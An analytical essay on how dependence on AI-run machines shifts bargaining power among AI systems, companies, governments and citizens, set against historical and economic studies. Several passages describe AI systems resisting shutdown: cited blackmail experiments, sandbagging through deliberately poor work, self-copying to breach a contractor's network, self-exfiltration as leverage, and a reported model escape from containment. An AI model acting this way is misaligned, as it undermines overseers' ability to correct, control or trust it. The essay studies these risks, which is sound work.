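An AI system can have aims, in the sense relevant here, without having feelings. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts something as goal-directed if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs. An AI agent that notices a late delivery and finds another supplier fits this definition, while a tractor on a fixed route hardly does. To use people's dependence on it, however, a system would need aims beyond its task that involve something people can grant, such as more computing time or a promise not to replace it. There is some evidence that such aims can arise. The paper cites experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

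Current AI models regularly withhold work by declining requests, mostly because their developers trained them to, and the developers can retrain them. Deliberately poor work would be harder to detect than a refusal, as it was among enslaved people on plantations.

AI systems may be able to coordinate more easily than slaves could. Copies of one model start out identical, so a thousand of them facing the same situation might all refuse without exchanging a message. But Arbel and colleagues point out that copies can have different tasks and memories, and may pursue competing goals. In their hypothetical example, a household assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' systems and break into a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell afterwards how many actors took part.

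Machines also gain less power from acting alike than from coordinating. If every nursing robot stopped because of the same flaw, patients would suffer, but no one would be demanding anything in return for resuming work. Similarity also helps whoever controls the machines. Unlike a planter, a developer can test one copy to learn how the others are likely to behave, and correct all of them with a single update.

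The greatest weakness in AI systems' position is that their owners can easily replace them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, observe that an owner has strong reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. A company can also delete a misbehaving copy and start another at almost no cost, whereas a planter who killed a slave destroyed expensive property.

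This limits how much a model could extract from the leased town, which would lose $35 million a year without its machines. If the company could load another developer's model onto them within a week, a refusal by the old model would cost the town about $0.7 million, assuming that losses accrue evenly. A model's power over people depends on how hard it is to replace, while the company's power depends on how hard the whole service is to replace. Models would have as much power as the company if every available model refused in the same circumstances, which is possible if developers train their models in similar ways.

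An AI system's outside option in bargaining with its developer is to run somewhere else. If a model could copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach, and pay for them, the threat of switching it off would give the developer much less leverage. Containing models therefore limits their bargaining power as well as improving security.

### What AI systems could want from people

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire great power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He suggests that such systems might seek power over people for two reasons, to use human labour and to prevent people from shutting them down or building a rival.

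Both reasons apply only to moderately capable systems. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from their anger. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and accepts that it may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might have no use for it.

Even within that range, force may be a poor choice, because people would retaliate, probably with the help of AI systems they still controlled. Countries often trade for one another's labour because war is expensive and either side may lose. An AI system might likewise hire people, though Bales notes that it could still exert power through economic pressure.

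A system could also ruin people's lives without controlling them, by taking the land and energy they need. Bales calls the loss of the ability to build a decent life *incapacitation*, and humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation *disenfranchisement*. How far either would go depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals. A program asked to judge one share purchase within the next minute has no use for the world's resources, but one meant to make as much money as possible, for ever, might always have a use for more. Bales regards the case for expecting such boundless goals as speculative and is sceptical of the more apocalyptic conclusions.

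Bales writes mainly about AI systems that might need people, but in the leased town people need the machines. This dependence would make economic pressure more attractive to an AI system with aims of its own. The system could apply pressure by stopping work, without overpowering anyone, and if people switched it off as punishment, they would lose the harvest too. Dependence can therefore give a system some of the protection that slaves lacked, but only while no other system can take over its work.

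### Owners, suppliers and governments

The leasing company meets all four conditions in its dealings with the town. It wants money and water rights, it can withhold the codes, and its managers can make one decision for every machine. The town cannot punish it or quickly replace it. The company is much weaker against its own government, because a court can fine it and officials can seize its property.

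Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the same kind of power on a far larger scale if a few firms come to dominate AI. They could deny whole countries access to critical applications, which he calls the equivalent of a national strike, and could ruin firms they disliked in the same way. He also thinks governments would draw such firms into the security state, so that company and government would act together. His argument depends on how well the leading firms are protected from competition, because if others could match their models cheaply, a country that was cut off could switch to another supplier.

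In practice the company would probably depend on its own suppliers. It might rent its AI model from a developer and run it on a cloud operator's computers, which contain another firm's chips. Several parties could then stop the town's machines.

| Party | How it could stop the work | How soon | What it would still need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing company | Withhold the next code | Within a month | A model and computers to run it |
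| AI developer | Close access to the model | At once | Machines that accept the model's instructions |
| Cloud operator | Shut down the computers | At once | The model and the machines |
| Chip maker | Refuse to sell more chips | Over years, as old chips fail | Everything else |
| Government with jurisdiction | Order any of these firms to stop | As soon as they obey | Staff who can run the system |

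Any one of these parties can stop the work, but directing it requires several of them to cooperate. If the leasing company wanted the clinic to turn away the council's supporters, the developer might refuse to let its model do that, and the cloud operator might end the contract.

Splitting control in this way makes abuse less likely but stoppages more likely. If the company, the developer, the cloud operator and the government each had an independent 2% chance of deciding to stop the work in any year, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 8%. If each also had a 2% chance of supporting some abusive use, and all four had to agree, the chance of agreement would be about one in six million. But the decisions are not independent if one government can give orders to all three firms.

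Giving more parties a veto does not increase the total they can take. Any one of the four could threaten the town with the loss of $35 million a year, but together they cannot get more than that. If each insisted on $10 million, the town would do better to let the lease end, and all four would lose its business. The legal scholar Michael Heller described a similar problem in post-communist Moscow, where shops stood empty because too many owners could each block their use.

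A second supplier at any stage removes the veto there. If two cloud operators can run the nursing software, neither can close the clinic alone. The town might therefore find out which stage has only one supplier and spend its money on adding a second.

### Who can halt OpenAI's models

A monitoring procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026 gives some evidence of who can stop AI models in practice. It covers the company's more capable models during training and testing. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

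On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind.

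OpenAI published a fuller account on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In this case OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the model and used it. They also decided when to resume, and the model did not bargain for its freedom. However, the reported failure of the kill switch shows that people can have the authority to stop a system without being able to. A 35-second halt is useful only if someone notices the problem and the order gets through.

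Pausing a research model is also much easier than pausing one that people rely on. OpenAI lost some training time, but no clinics had to close. A similar switch on a service that ran hospitals would be a safety device, but someone malicious could use it for extortion. Its holder might also hesitate to use it in an emergency, because patients would be harmed either way.

Firms also hesitate to stop because a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing the release of some models in August, and OpenAI was pausing some of its work, but neither was stopping. If a government made safety documentation a legal condition of further training, its officials would share control over whether a system runs and could keep it off when its developer wanted it back on.

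### Economic rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems some of the power they now lack, by allowing them to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not AI systems have any welfare of their own.

They argue that present law sets people and capable AI systems against each other. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner will want to replace it if its goals differ from their own. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to attack sooner. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because people could withdraw it whenever that suited them.

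Trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange. People might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a cancer. Once both sides expect many such exchanges, peace is worth more to them than victory. War also destroys resources. If it would destroy 20% of them and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than that.

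For this to work, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because using its own chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it is better off doing the work itself and letting them starve.

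One objection is that these rights would put AI systems in a position to use people's dependence on them. A system with contract rights could lawfully refuse work. With property rights, it could rent its own computers, which would give it an outside option and make it harder to replace. If it owned the tractors and nursing robots, it would control the labour that people depend on.

Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but argue that rights increase it only if a system is already fairly powerful and uses its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needs to fear people or trade with them. Without rights, they say, such a system would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends on the prediction that the system would attack. If monitoring and retraining would have kept it under control, giving it property makes people less safe.

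They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could confiscate the assets of any system that did. They would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because a system that could coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer need to cooperate with people.

The Mamluks rebelled when a new sultan began to replace them, which fits the warning that owners can provoke rebellion. But they were no longer legally slaves, and their rebellion succeeded because an earlier sultan had armed and trained them. Their case suggests that the duties of AI systems would matter more than their rights, and that someone other than the systems would have to be able to enforce those duties.

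Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, and expect that people would unite to withdraw them after a serious attack. They underestimate how dependent people would be on the systems by then. A town that had relied for ten years on machines owned by an AI system would face the $35 million loss if it withdrew the system's rights and the machines stopped. Its residents might therefore vote to keep those rights even if they all agreed that granting them had been a mistake.

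Arbel and colleagues propose a more cautious version, the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property and make contracts, and courts could fine or dissolve it. They consider the objection that such companies might come to control much of the economy, and reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. The human owner could also take all the assets and close the company. If an A-corp leased the town its machines, the AI systems would run the business from day to day, but the owner could still threaten to close it, and the state could still tell the owner what to do.

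## What people lose when their own work is no longer needed

In one version of the leased town, half the people work in the company's only battery factory, and the company would lose $32 million a year by leaving. If the company automates the factory, it would lose only $2 million a year by leaving, but the town would need the machines as much as before. The company's power advantage over the town would therefore rise from $3 million to $33 million. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect robots to make employers less reliant on workers, while users may come to rely on the robots' owners.

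### Why economies and states have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same thought to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a firm. Kulveit and colleagues think that even more of people's influence comes from being needed, and that this is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people.

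In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most households depend on someone's work for the money they spend, so firms have to produce what workers want to buy. If AI systems did the work, the money would go to the systems' owners, and firms would produce what those owners wanted instead. Employers would have a reason to choose machines even where people did a job equally well, because employing people means payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and a stronger reason to automate.

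Governments have needed their people's work, taxes and military service. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people willing to serve in the police. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with AI and replaced its police and soldiers with machines would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

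Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but people have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the government does. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get food and housing in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first outcome could leave people with more power to live as they like, in Bales's sense, while in the second they would lose that power as well as their influence. Either outcome could happen even if no AI system seized anything and each did just what its user asked.

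The argument depends on the claim that institutions looked after people in the past because they needed them. The historical evidence only partly supports this.

### Strikes, taxes and military service

Coal miners had unusual leverage in the early twentieth century. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that this came from how coal was transported. Industry burned coal every day, and it reached the furnaces along a few railway lines and through a few ports, so a fairly small number of miners, railwaymen and dockers could bring a country to a halt. In 1912 about a million British miners stopped work, and within five weeks Parliament had passed a law on minimum wages in the mines. Oil needed fewer workers, and a tanker could change course if one port closed.

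Two British miners' strikes show how quickly workers can lose the leverage that comes from being needed. In the winter of 1972 miners struck for seven weeks, and their pickets kept fuel from reaching power stations. The government cut off electricity to homes and factories in rotation, and then conceded a large pay rise. When the miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up stocks of coal at the power stations and could burn more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted a year and failed. Britain still got most of its electricity from coal, but it could now do without the strikers for long enough to defeat them.

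Full automation would protect an employer from strikes as a stockpile does, but without ever running out. Before then, however, some workers might gain leverage. If machines did every task in a port except one, the few people who did that task could close the whole port until someone automated it too.

Taxes gave people a different kind of leverage. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites historians of early modern England and France who have argued that people demanded representation when kings tried to raise taxes. But it also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

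The evidence on military service is also mixed. In 1918, with millions of men in uniform, the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for the war in Vietnam. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. A state's need for soldiers seems to have helped groups that could already press a claim. Similarly, a planter's need for field hands gave them little power while he could punish them individually.

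### Riots and the British vote in 1832

People can also frighten a government that has little use for their work. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which spread across the English countryside. Many rioters smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The following spring, the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to extend the franchise, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to get a safer majority. He won, and the bill became the Great Reform Act of 1832.

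Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots helped the reformers win. They counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared this count with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, adjusting for their results in 1830. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards reform. By the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gain, and other methods give effects two to five times as large.

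Riots might have broken out mostly in places that already leaned towards reform. Aidt and Franck separated the effect of the riots from that of local politics by using travel time from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, which predicts how many riots a place would see because the unrest spread from there along the roads. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, most of which took place before the unrest.

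The result counts against the idea that people have influence only while someone needs their labour, but the labourers did not get the vote. Fear of the poor had persuaded existing voters to share power with the middle class. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were people with property, so Grey's party expected their support. Both main parties backed the repression of the riots, and the government hanged 19 rioters and shipped almost 500 to Australia.

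Unrest was also only one of several causes. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote that the bill survived by one member. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support mattered, and that some members of Parliament backed the bill because their counties would gain seats. Violent unrest in towns influenced members somewhat, but unrest in the countryside did not. The two studies can both be right, since one concerns voters who had seen riots nearby and the other concerns politicians in London. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats of revolution also brought reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

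The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained why a frightened elite would offer votes instead of money. The elite can break a promise of higher wages once the crowds have gone home. The right to vote is harder to take back, so it lets people turn a brief moment of strength into lasting influence. The elite would have less to fear from a crowd if machines did the policing.

### Governments that live on oil

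Oil-rich countries offer the closest existing test of what happens when a government's income does not depend on its citizens' work. A state funded mainly by such income is called a *rentier state*. It can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and spend more on its security forces.

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He controlled for income, the share of Muslims in the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. He estimated that oil would lower the score of a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This contrast fits the rentier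 argument well, because farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports and brings the state less money.

Oil's effect on democracy was much weaker in richer countries. Ross's model implies that an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. He saw no discernible harm to democracy from the large oil finds in Norway, Britain and the United States.

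Ross acknowledges a weakness of his method in a footnote. Saudi Arabia might be undemocratic for reasons much older than its oil, so someone comparing it with Sweden could wrongly blame the oil. A safer method, called *fixed effects*, compares each country with itself over time. When Ross used it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back as far as 1800 to follow countries before and after they began to rely on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, they judged that at most eight might have suffered politically from their resources.

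Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that non-producers did so more than twice as often after 1980. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so oil gave rulers much less money of their own. The post-1980 effect remains when each country is compared with itself over time. Andersen and Ross add that many of the 53 countries became more democratic only because the whole world did, and that countries without oil moved further.

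There is a good reason to split the data, and the results are similar for any split year from 1982 to 1990. This reduces the concern that Ross, who was defending his own earlier result, used hindsight to choose a convenient year. His review of the wider research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), describes the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer as robust. The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites findings by the political scientist Thad Dunning that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours.

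On balance, the evidence suggests that income from outside the labour force helps dictators stay in power, but there is little sign that it turns rich democracies into dictatorships. This second finding offers limited reassurance, because no rich democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' labour altogether. Norway's fuel exports, for example, were worth about 13% of its GDP in 1995, so Norwegians' work still produced most of the country's income.

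The Gulf states also complicate the claim that being needed brings good treatment. Almost nine tenths of Qatar's residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but cannot vote and have few political rights. Qatari citizens, whose work matters much less, get free health care and well-paid public jobs. The citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, since they live well but have little say in how they are governed.

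### When growth comes from computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages and growth if computers could do every kind of work. In his model, people and *compute*, meaning the total capacity of the economy's computers, can both do each task:

work done = human work + compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work

He assumes that every task needs a finite amount of compute, however large, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

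Restrepo calls a task a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its value. He suggests that growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is *supplementary* because growth can continue without more of it. If only people did a bottleneck task, their fixed number would limit growth, and the task would keep rising in value until automating it was worth the money. Computers therefore end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may do some of the same work alongside them.

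If all work is a bottleneck, output then follows a simple formula, in which A is the output from one unit of compute:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all human work)

A worker earns the compute needed to replace them multiplied by A, the output per unit of compute. Wages stop rising with the economy, but they do not fall to zero, because a computer doing a person's job cannot do something else at the same time. In the example below, all human work is worth 100 units of compute, and each unit produces one unit of output.

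| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income | Fall in output if half the people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The workers in the last row are no poorer than those in the first, but a general strike would reduce output by 1% instead of by half. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. A human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the combined computing power of eight billion brains still far exceeds that of all computers, but it would be a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁴.

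Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed, because otherwise people could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This outside option has the same weakness as the leased town's. Restrepo acknowledges that people would need land and energy, which the AI economy would also be bidding for. They would also need the tools and skills of the old economy, and after ten years of leasing, the town could produce only $45 million of the $60 million it once made by hand.

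The guarantee also covers workers only as a group. When an advance in AI suddenly automates the last task that workers in a trade can do, wages in that trade drop at once. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, and that workers might still lose by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that employers would keep paying workers what their work is worth if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

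Other economists question whether machines would take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep a place in production if no amount of compute could do some essential physical task, or if compute stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies that humans "will indeed be missed", because people will have to direct AI systems, check their work and accept liability for it. Any of these conditions would leave some workers with leverage, though perhaps only a few. The need for someone to accept liability comes partly from law, so a legislature could preserve it by requiring a human signature, or abolish it.

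### Labour's share of income as a measure of power

One proposal would track people's loss of power with a single number. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as

human wages ÷ (human wages + earnings of AI labour)

The measure falls from 1, when people do all the work, to 0, when machines do. Stiefenhofer assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI labour expands, so the steep decline in the graph follows from that assumption.

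The measure also depends heavily on what AI labour costs. It rises as machines get cheaper, even though cheaper machines make people easier to replace. Suppose machines do 90% of the work at a hundredth of the human wage. People then receive 92% of all labour income, so by this measure they have kept nearly all their power, although machines could probably soon do the rest of their work.

The measure covers only wages. It would be 0 once people stopped working, even if every citizen owned an equal share of the AI systems and elected the government that regulated them. English labourers in 1830 would score the maximum of 1 because no AI competed with them, even though they had no vote and little land.

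The more familiar measure, labour's share of GDP, has related problems. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. In that time, union membership rose to about a third of American workers and then fell to about a tenth, so the share is a poor guide to how well workers could use their leverage. It also understates what employers would lose if everyone stopped work, which today would be far more than 60% of output, just as losing electricity would reduce output by more than people spend on it. In the simple version of Restrepo's model, by contrast, the share exactly equals the loss from a general strike, because machines can do everything people do.

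Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. A more direct measure of leverage would be what employers and governments lose when people withhold their work. Researchers could compare how much output strikes stopped in the same industry before and after it automated.

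### Whether votes, shares and human services would be enough

People who no longer had to work might still own part of the machines. In the last row of the table, someone who owned 1% of the compute would earn 99 units, almost as much as the whole workforce. Broad ownership could therefore replace wages many times over. But the richest tenth of American households own about 90% of household-owned shares, and most people who live on wages own little or nothing. Small owners would also fall behind if they spent their dividends while others reinvested. If total compute grew by 20% a year and a family's holding stayed the same, its share of the total would halve in about four years, and the family would lose power relative to other owners even if its income did not fall.

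The value of shares and other property depends on courts enforcing the owners' rights. For example, the A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues would by law keep AI-run companies under human ownership, so its owners would depend on the state to defend their title. Large owners of AI would want their own property to be secure, and might support general rules that protect everyone's. But they could also support rules that protect data centres better than small farms.

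Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to see the human struggle. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch even in therapy, though perhaps at a price that nobody would pay. If buyers always spent 5% of their income on services that only people could provide, total wages in the last row would be 500 instead of 100, and would rise with the economy. This would give many people a good living, but less leverage than the miners had, because a country needs heat in winter more than it needs football. Their income would also depend on the tastes of the people who owned the machines.

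The strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people keep their votes whether or not their work is needed. Retired people no longer work, and most would be useless to an army, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and seldom dare to cut them. But workers also support pensions, because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, nearly all voters would be in the pensioners' position, without a working population to back them.

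### When everyone's income comes from the state

Redistribution would make up for lost wages but could create a new dependence on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain economic leverage over them.

Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year and could earn $35,000 with another employer. Her employer can make demands that cost her up to $5,000 a year before she would do better to leave. Then a machine replaces her, and the state pays her the same $40,000. Without that payment she could earn only $8,000, so an official who could stop it could make demands that cost her up to $32,000 a year. She also can't move to another country as easily as she could have changed employers.

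An official's power over someone who lives on a basic income depends on the rules. If the law entitles every resident to the same amount, and a court would restore her payment with arrears within a month, the most she could lose is the use of about $2,700 for a few weeks. If officials can decide who deserves the money, or can take months to hear an appeal, they have much more power over her. A basic income can protect people from domination by employers, but it protects them from the state only if officials cannot withhold it at will.

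Votes help most against a cut that hurts everyone, but even then they may not reverse it. In Alaska, a public fund built from oil income has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it from about $2,000 to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend became a central issue in the next election. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay it in full, but the legislature then approved less than he had promised. Most Alaskans also had other income, so the cut did not threaten their whole livelihood.

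Votes protect minorities much less. A government could cut payments to one region, or to people who had joined a protest, and keep the support of everyone else. It might even share the savings among its own voters. Equal payments written into a constitution would make this harder, provided judges could enforce them and the people running the payment system obeyed the judges.

Elections give voters control over public money only to the extent that the government controls the companies that earn it. If a few AI companies paid for nearly all public spending and could credibly threaten to move or shut down, a government might give way to them whatever its voters wanted. People would then depend on a state that itself depended on the companies. Restrepo mentions treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. Public ownership would reduce the companies' hold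 over the government, but it would also give the government more control. Giving each person a share that officials could not cancel would spread that control more widely.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain the vote as a lasting concession, which suggests that people should seek such guarantees while employers still need workers and governments still need taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments would have less to lose by taking rights back as citizens contributed less. A guarantee that depended only on the next legislature's goodwill could therefore become weakest when people had nothing else to live on.

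## How economic, political and military control differ

A legal right to an income protects people only if courts and police will enforce it against whoever controls the machines. How far they can do so depends on how power through dependence compares with rule by law and rule by force. The table describes each in its usual form, although governments combine them. Tilly observes in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that governments differ from other organisations in tending to monopolise concentrated violence. Most laws therefore have some force behind them.

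| | Economic dependence | Political control | Military control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target loses | Goods, services or income, down to its outside option | Money, liberty or legal rights, usually within set limits | Life, safety, property or freedom of movement |
| What using it costs the holder | Lost sales, and other customers who start looking for alternatives | Officials, courts and public support | Soldiers, equipment and retaliation |
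| How fast it works | Seconds for a running service, years for withheld investment | Usually months, or hours in an emergency | Minutes to strike, years to occupy |
| How specific its commands can be | Vague in a market, precise from a sole supplier | Precise, and the same for large groups | Precise, but only within reach of the soldiers |
| Whether it needs willing people | A few technicians and managers | Many officials, and a public that mostly complies | Many soldiers and officers |
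| How visible it is | Often hard to see | Mostly public | Obvious once in use |
| How people can resist | Other suppliers, reserves, joint bargaining, law | Votes, lawsuits, protest, evasion | Flight, fighting, allies, mutiny |

### Losses and costs

A supplier that leaves can reduce its customers only to their outside option, which is worth $45 million a year in the leased town. An army can push them much lower by burning the fields, and it can kill people who never dealt with it. A supplier's demands therefore have a ceiling, while an attacker can demand nearly everything people would give up to stay alive. A court can usually fine or imprison someone only up to a limit set in advance, but a resident can't escape a fine by refusing to deal with the state, unless they move abroad.

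Economic and military harm become more alike when there is no alternative supplier. A patient on an automated ventilator will die if it stops, whether the supplier has ended the contract or a shell has hit the power line.

With all three kinds of control, the controller loses least when a threat is enough. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses the fee and frightens its other customers. An attacker loses soldiers and often destroys what it wanted to capture. Enforcing the law costs very little per person as long as most people obey. The US tax agency spends about 35 cents to collect each $100, partly because employers deduct most income tax before they pay wages. The sociologist Michael Mann notes in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) that before about 1850 no state could tax people's income at source without the consent of their neighbours or kin.

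### Speed and precision

Economic power can be the fastest or the slowest of the three. A cloud operator can close an account in seconds, but if owners stop building factories, the effect on jobs may take years to show. Mann describes this slower kind in *The Sources of Social Power*, where he calls economic change slow and cumulative, unlike the change armies bring. A missile can land within minutes, though an army may need years to subdue the place it hits. Political control through the courts usually takes months. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, but it has no effect until someone carries it out.

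Mann also distinguishes *authoritative* power, in which people knowingly obey commands, from *diffused* power, which constrains people without commands. Armies and governments rely mostly on commands, whereas markets mostly constrain people without them. For example, when the price of bread rises, poor families eat less of it although nobody told them to.

A sole supplier can also give orders, and software lets it target them very narrowly. An oil embargo affects every driver in a country, but the leasing company could make its tractors skip one councillor's field or have the clinic's software turn away one family.

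Soldiers can give equally precise orders to anyone within reach, but force works better for some tasks than for others. A guard with a gun can more easily make a programmer leave a building than make her write good software, because he cannot tell whether she is doing her best.

### Helpers, visibility and resistance

A company that leases automated labour to a town can cut the town off by having one or two employees let the machines' codes lapse, and those employees need not know why. A government that wanted to starve the same town would need officials to draft the order, judges to uphold it and police to stop the lorries. Any of them might refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

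Economic pressure is easier to miss than laws, which governments normally publish, or soldiers in the street. Baldwin points out that buyers and sellers have opposed interests, but a going price lets them agree so quickly that an observer sees little conflict. He also imagines someone who secretly raises the temperature in another person's room to get them to take off a sweater. The company could similarly delay a rival's building permits by three weeks and blame a backlog. The rival would have no reason to complain to a court, since it would not know that anyone had acted against it.

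A town can protect itself from a supplier by buying from a second one, but a second army would probably fight the first one in the area it was meant to protect. People have therefore mostly tried to put one army under the control of law, and have relied on its soldiers being unwilling to shoot their neighbours.

### Engels and Russell on what comes first

The German philosopher Eugen Dühring held that political force came first in history and that economic dependence was only its effect. His example was Robinson Crusoe, who enslaved Friday "sword in hand". Friedrich Engels gave two main replies in *Anti-Dühring* (1877).

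Engels's first reply was that Crusoe enslaved Friday to live off his work, so force was only the means and economic gain was the aim. This is the weaker of his two replies, because knowing what someone wants from force does not explain why it succeeds. His second was that Crusoe needed a sword, tools for Friday to work with and food to keep him alive, and somebody had to produce them. Engels added that if Friday appeared one morning with a loaded revolver, Crusoe would have to do the drudgery.

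Engels's best evidence comes from the navies of his own time. Warships had become armoured steamers whose engines turned the gun turrets, loaded the guns and raised the anchor. English yards had built all of Turkey's armoured ships, almost all of Russia's and most of Germany's. Only three steelworks in Europe, two of them in England, could make the heaviest guns, so a country that could not make them depended on a foreign supplier for its naval power.

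Armies need production, as Engels argued, but it does not follow that the richer side wins. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, gives counterexamples. Alexander was poorer than the Persians and the Romans were poorer than the Carthaginians, but both won and became rich by winning. Engels was also wrong about how industry would change war. He thought that rifles and field guns were already so good that no later invention could transform fighting on land, but tanks and aircraft did so a few decades later.

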